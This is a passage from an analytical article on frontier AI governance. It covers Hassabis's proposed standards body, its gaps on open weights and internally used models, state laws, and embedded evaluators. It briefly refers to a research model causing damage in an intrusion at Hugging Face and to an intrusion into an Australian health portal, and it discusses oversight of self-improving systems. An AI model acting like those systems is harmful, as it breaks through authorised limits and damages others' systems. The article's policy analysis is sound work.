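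Hassabis's exemption for less capable models sidesteps this charge, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*. The exemption protects small companies from the cost of testing, but it is less helpful to a company like Cohere. As soon as one of Cohere's models crossed the threshold, the company would face rules that its largest competitors had helped write.

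The other fear is that the body would be too lenient with those who fund it, and FINRA's record gives this some support. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label, though SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases and may be inclined to find fault. FINRA's former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply, which corresponds to an expected penalty of less than 1 in the game.

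A majority of independent board members would help, but independent experts are hard to find because most people in the field have worked for the companies or depend on them for access. According to 李, one candidate for scientific adviser to the planned body is Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He has also been unusually blunt about OpenAI's worst accident, so a formal tie to a company does not always stop someone from criticizing it. The working group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

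The critics disagree about who should set the standards. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that government must ultimately set them and make them compulsory, because companies that might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control. The sudden freeze on Anthropic's models in June lends some support to his concern about that control. Hassabis originally tried to address both objections by proposing a private body under federal supervision. The companies' current plan removes that supervision, so ARI's objection applies to it much more strongly.

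### Voluntary review, foreign models and open weights

In July, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who leads the non-profit safety laboratory LawZero, criticised the voluntary start. He understood the practical argument for it but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory system, as well as independent audits. Hassabis's essay contains no such roadmap. He hopes companies will take part in the meantime for the prestige, since testing would mark a laboratory as one of the best. That may attract a newcomer, but Google and OpenAI already have this prestige.

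A compulsory system would still have trouble with foreign developers. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* points out that access to the American market is the only motive Hassabis gives them to submit a model. This could be a strong motive for a company that sells to American customers. Kahn compares it to the way many countries rely on the US Food and Drug Administration's judgement of new medicines, but he adds that a government could still develop a dangerous model for its own military.

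Open models are harder still. A Chinese developer that releases its weights for free has few American sales to lose, and it cannot take the files back afterwards. The body would therefore have the least power to require a review before release in the cases where one would be most useful. Hassabis evidently sees the danger, since he told Axios in July that open models might have serious cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities within 18 months.

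### Models that a laboratory uses before release

The plan's largest gap is that reviewers would see a model only up to 30 days before its public release, but a laboratory can use it to develop its successors long before then. Under the plan, reviewers might never have seen the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

This matters especially for Hassabis because he fears a closed loop, which would run inside a laboratory. The essay mentions the need to control "recursively self-improving systems", but every test it describes takes place around a release. Only the power to coordinate a slowdown would clearly apply to development itself.

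Amodei's essay of 30 November addresses this stage directly. He would require companies to assess the risks of models they use only internally, and would let the authorities stop training above certain levels of capability if safeguards were missing, even without evidence of an immediate threat. He also suggests a wait, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company uses a much more capable model to develop further capabilities. Consecutive waits would allow about four to six such steps a year, however fast the AI worked. That would slow a self-improvement loop far more reliably than a review before release. It would also cost the leading companies more, and an inspector would need constant access to know when each wait should begin.

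### Warning about a race while running in it

The executives who ask for rules are also building the systems they warn about. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, said AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Bengio, who had earlier criticized voluntary review, went further on 8 October 2026 in "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies".

In November, the non-profit Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO" (November 2026). The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

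The leaders reply that they cannot end the race alone. Hassabis writes that the industry is "locked in" to commercial and geopolitical competition that has outpaced understanding of the technology. Amodei wants development to slow but considers a general halt neither feasible nor desirable. Altman and Brockman defend competition as a protection against concentrated power. They also say they would rather not build superintelligence than have humanity give up control of its future.

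The two-lab game supports part of this reply. A laboratory that accepts a large disadvantage on its own may lose its place to a less careful one, so a leader can want a slower race and stay in it without being a hypocrite. But an insincere leader has just as much reason to praise a rule that he expects never to arrive, so public statements are poor evidence of anyone's intentions. Better evidence comes from actions that work against a company's own interests, such as OpenAI's pauses in training, or support for a binding law when a weaker one is available. By this test, Anthropic's withdrawn commitment counts against it, and Amodei's call for an authority that could block his own models counts in his favour.

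It is unclear whether Bengio's advice would make the laboratories safer. If only the most careful people leave, the companies may continue with fewer staff who would investigate an alarm or insist on stopping a run. Departures could still put pressure on a company that depends on scarce talent. They would also help staff the evaluators and the standards body, which need people who understand frontier models and no longer answer to the companies that build them.

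### What already checks the companies

Three states have passed AI laws, while the federal government relies on promises. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers large developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026). Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of such companies, according to Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026).

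| Check | Status | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Published safety framework, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | In force from the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
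| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, external auditor, board committee |
| Hassabis's standards body | Proposed | Review up to 30 days before release, compulsory later |

These laws make it harder to hide an accident, but a reporting deadline does little until a company has noticed one. OpenAI revealed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion two days after it stopped the tests, so a 72-hour limit would not have led to earlier disclosure. A deadline might have helped more with the intrusion into the Australian health portal, which OpenAI took 30 days to report to the Australian government. That is twice as long as California allows for a report to the state, although California's law may not cover such an incident.

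New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million, and a far smaller share for the largest companies. Bad publicity and the risk of further penalties may deter companies more than the fine.

Outside assessors who work within AI companies can see what the state laws and a review before release would miss. In "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees', and compared them to the examiners that regulators place in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with "Our first phase of embedded assessments", which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently,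 though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

Of the existing checks, this comes closest to Hassabis's call for third-party evaluators, and it covers models before release. Its weakness is that it is voluntary and each company sets some of the terms. Anthropic's redactions to METR's speedup study showed that even when assessors have access, the public may not be able to check their conclusions. Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to withdraw after an embarrassing report.

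Governments outside the US have mostly offered principles. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that "humans have to remain in control of this technology", as WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reported. Hassabis endorsed this position online. It doesn't specify which decisions need human approval or what happens to a company that removes it.

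Four days later at Buckingham Palace, Hassabis backed a second set of principles, ten guidelines for AI that King Charles presented to executives from the main companies. The guidelines include human control and shared responsibility for foreseeable harm, but are not intended to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Burnham hopes to turn his own position into a global agreement during Britain's G20 presidency, and wants G20 leaders to ratify it in Manchester in November 2027.
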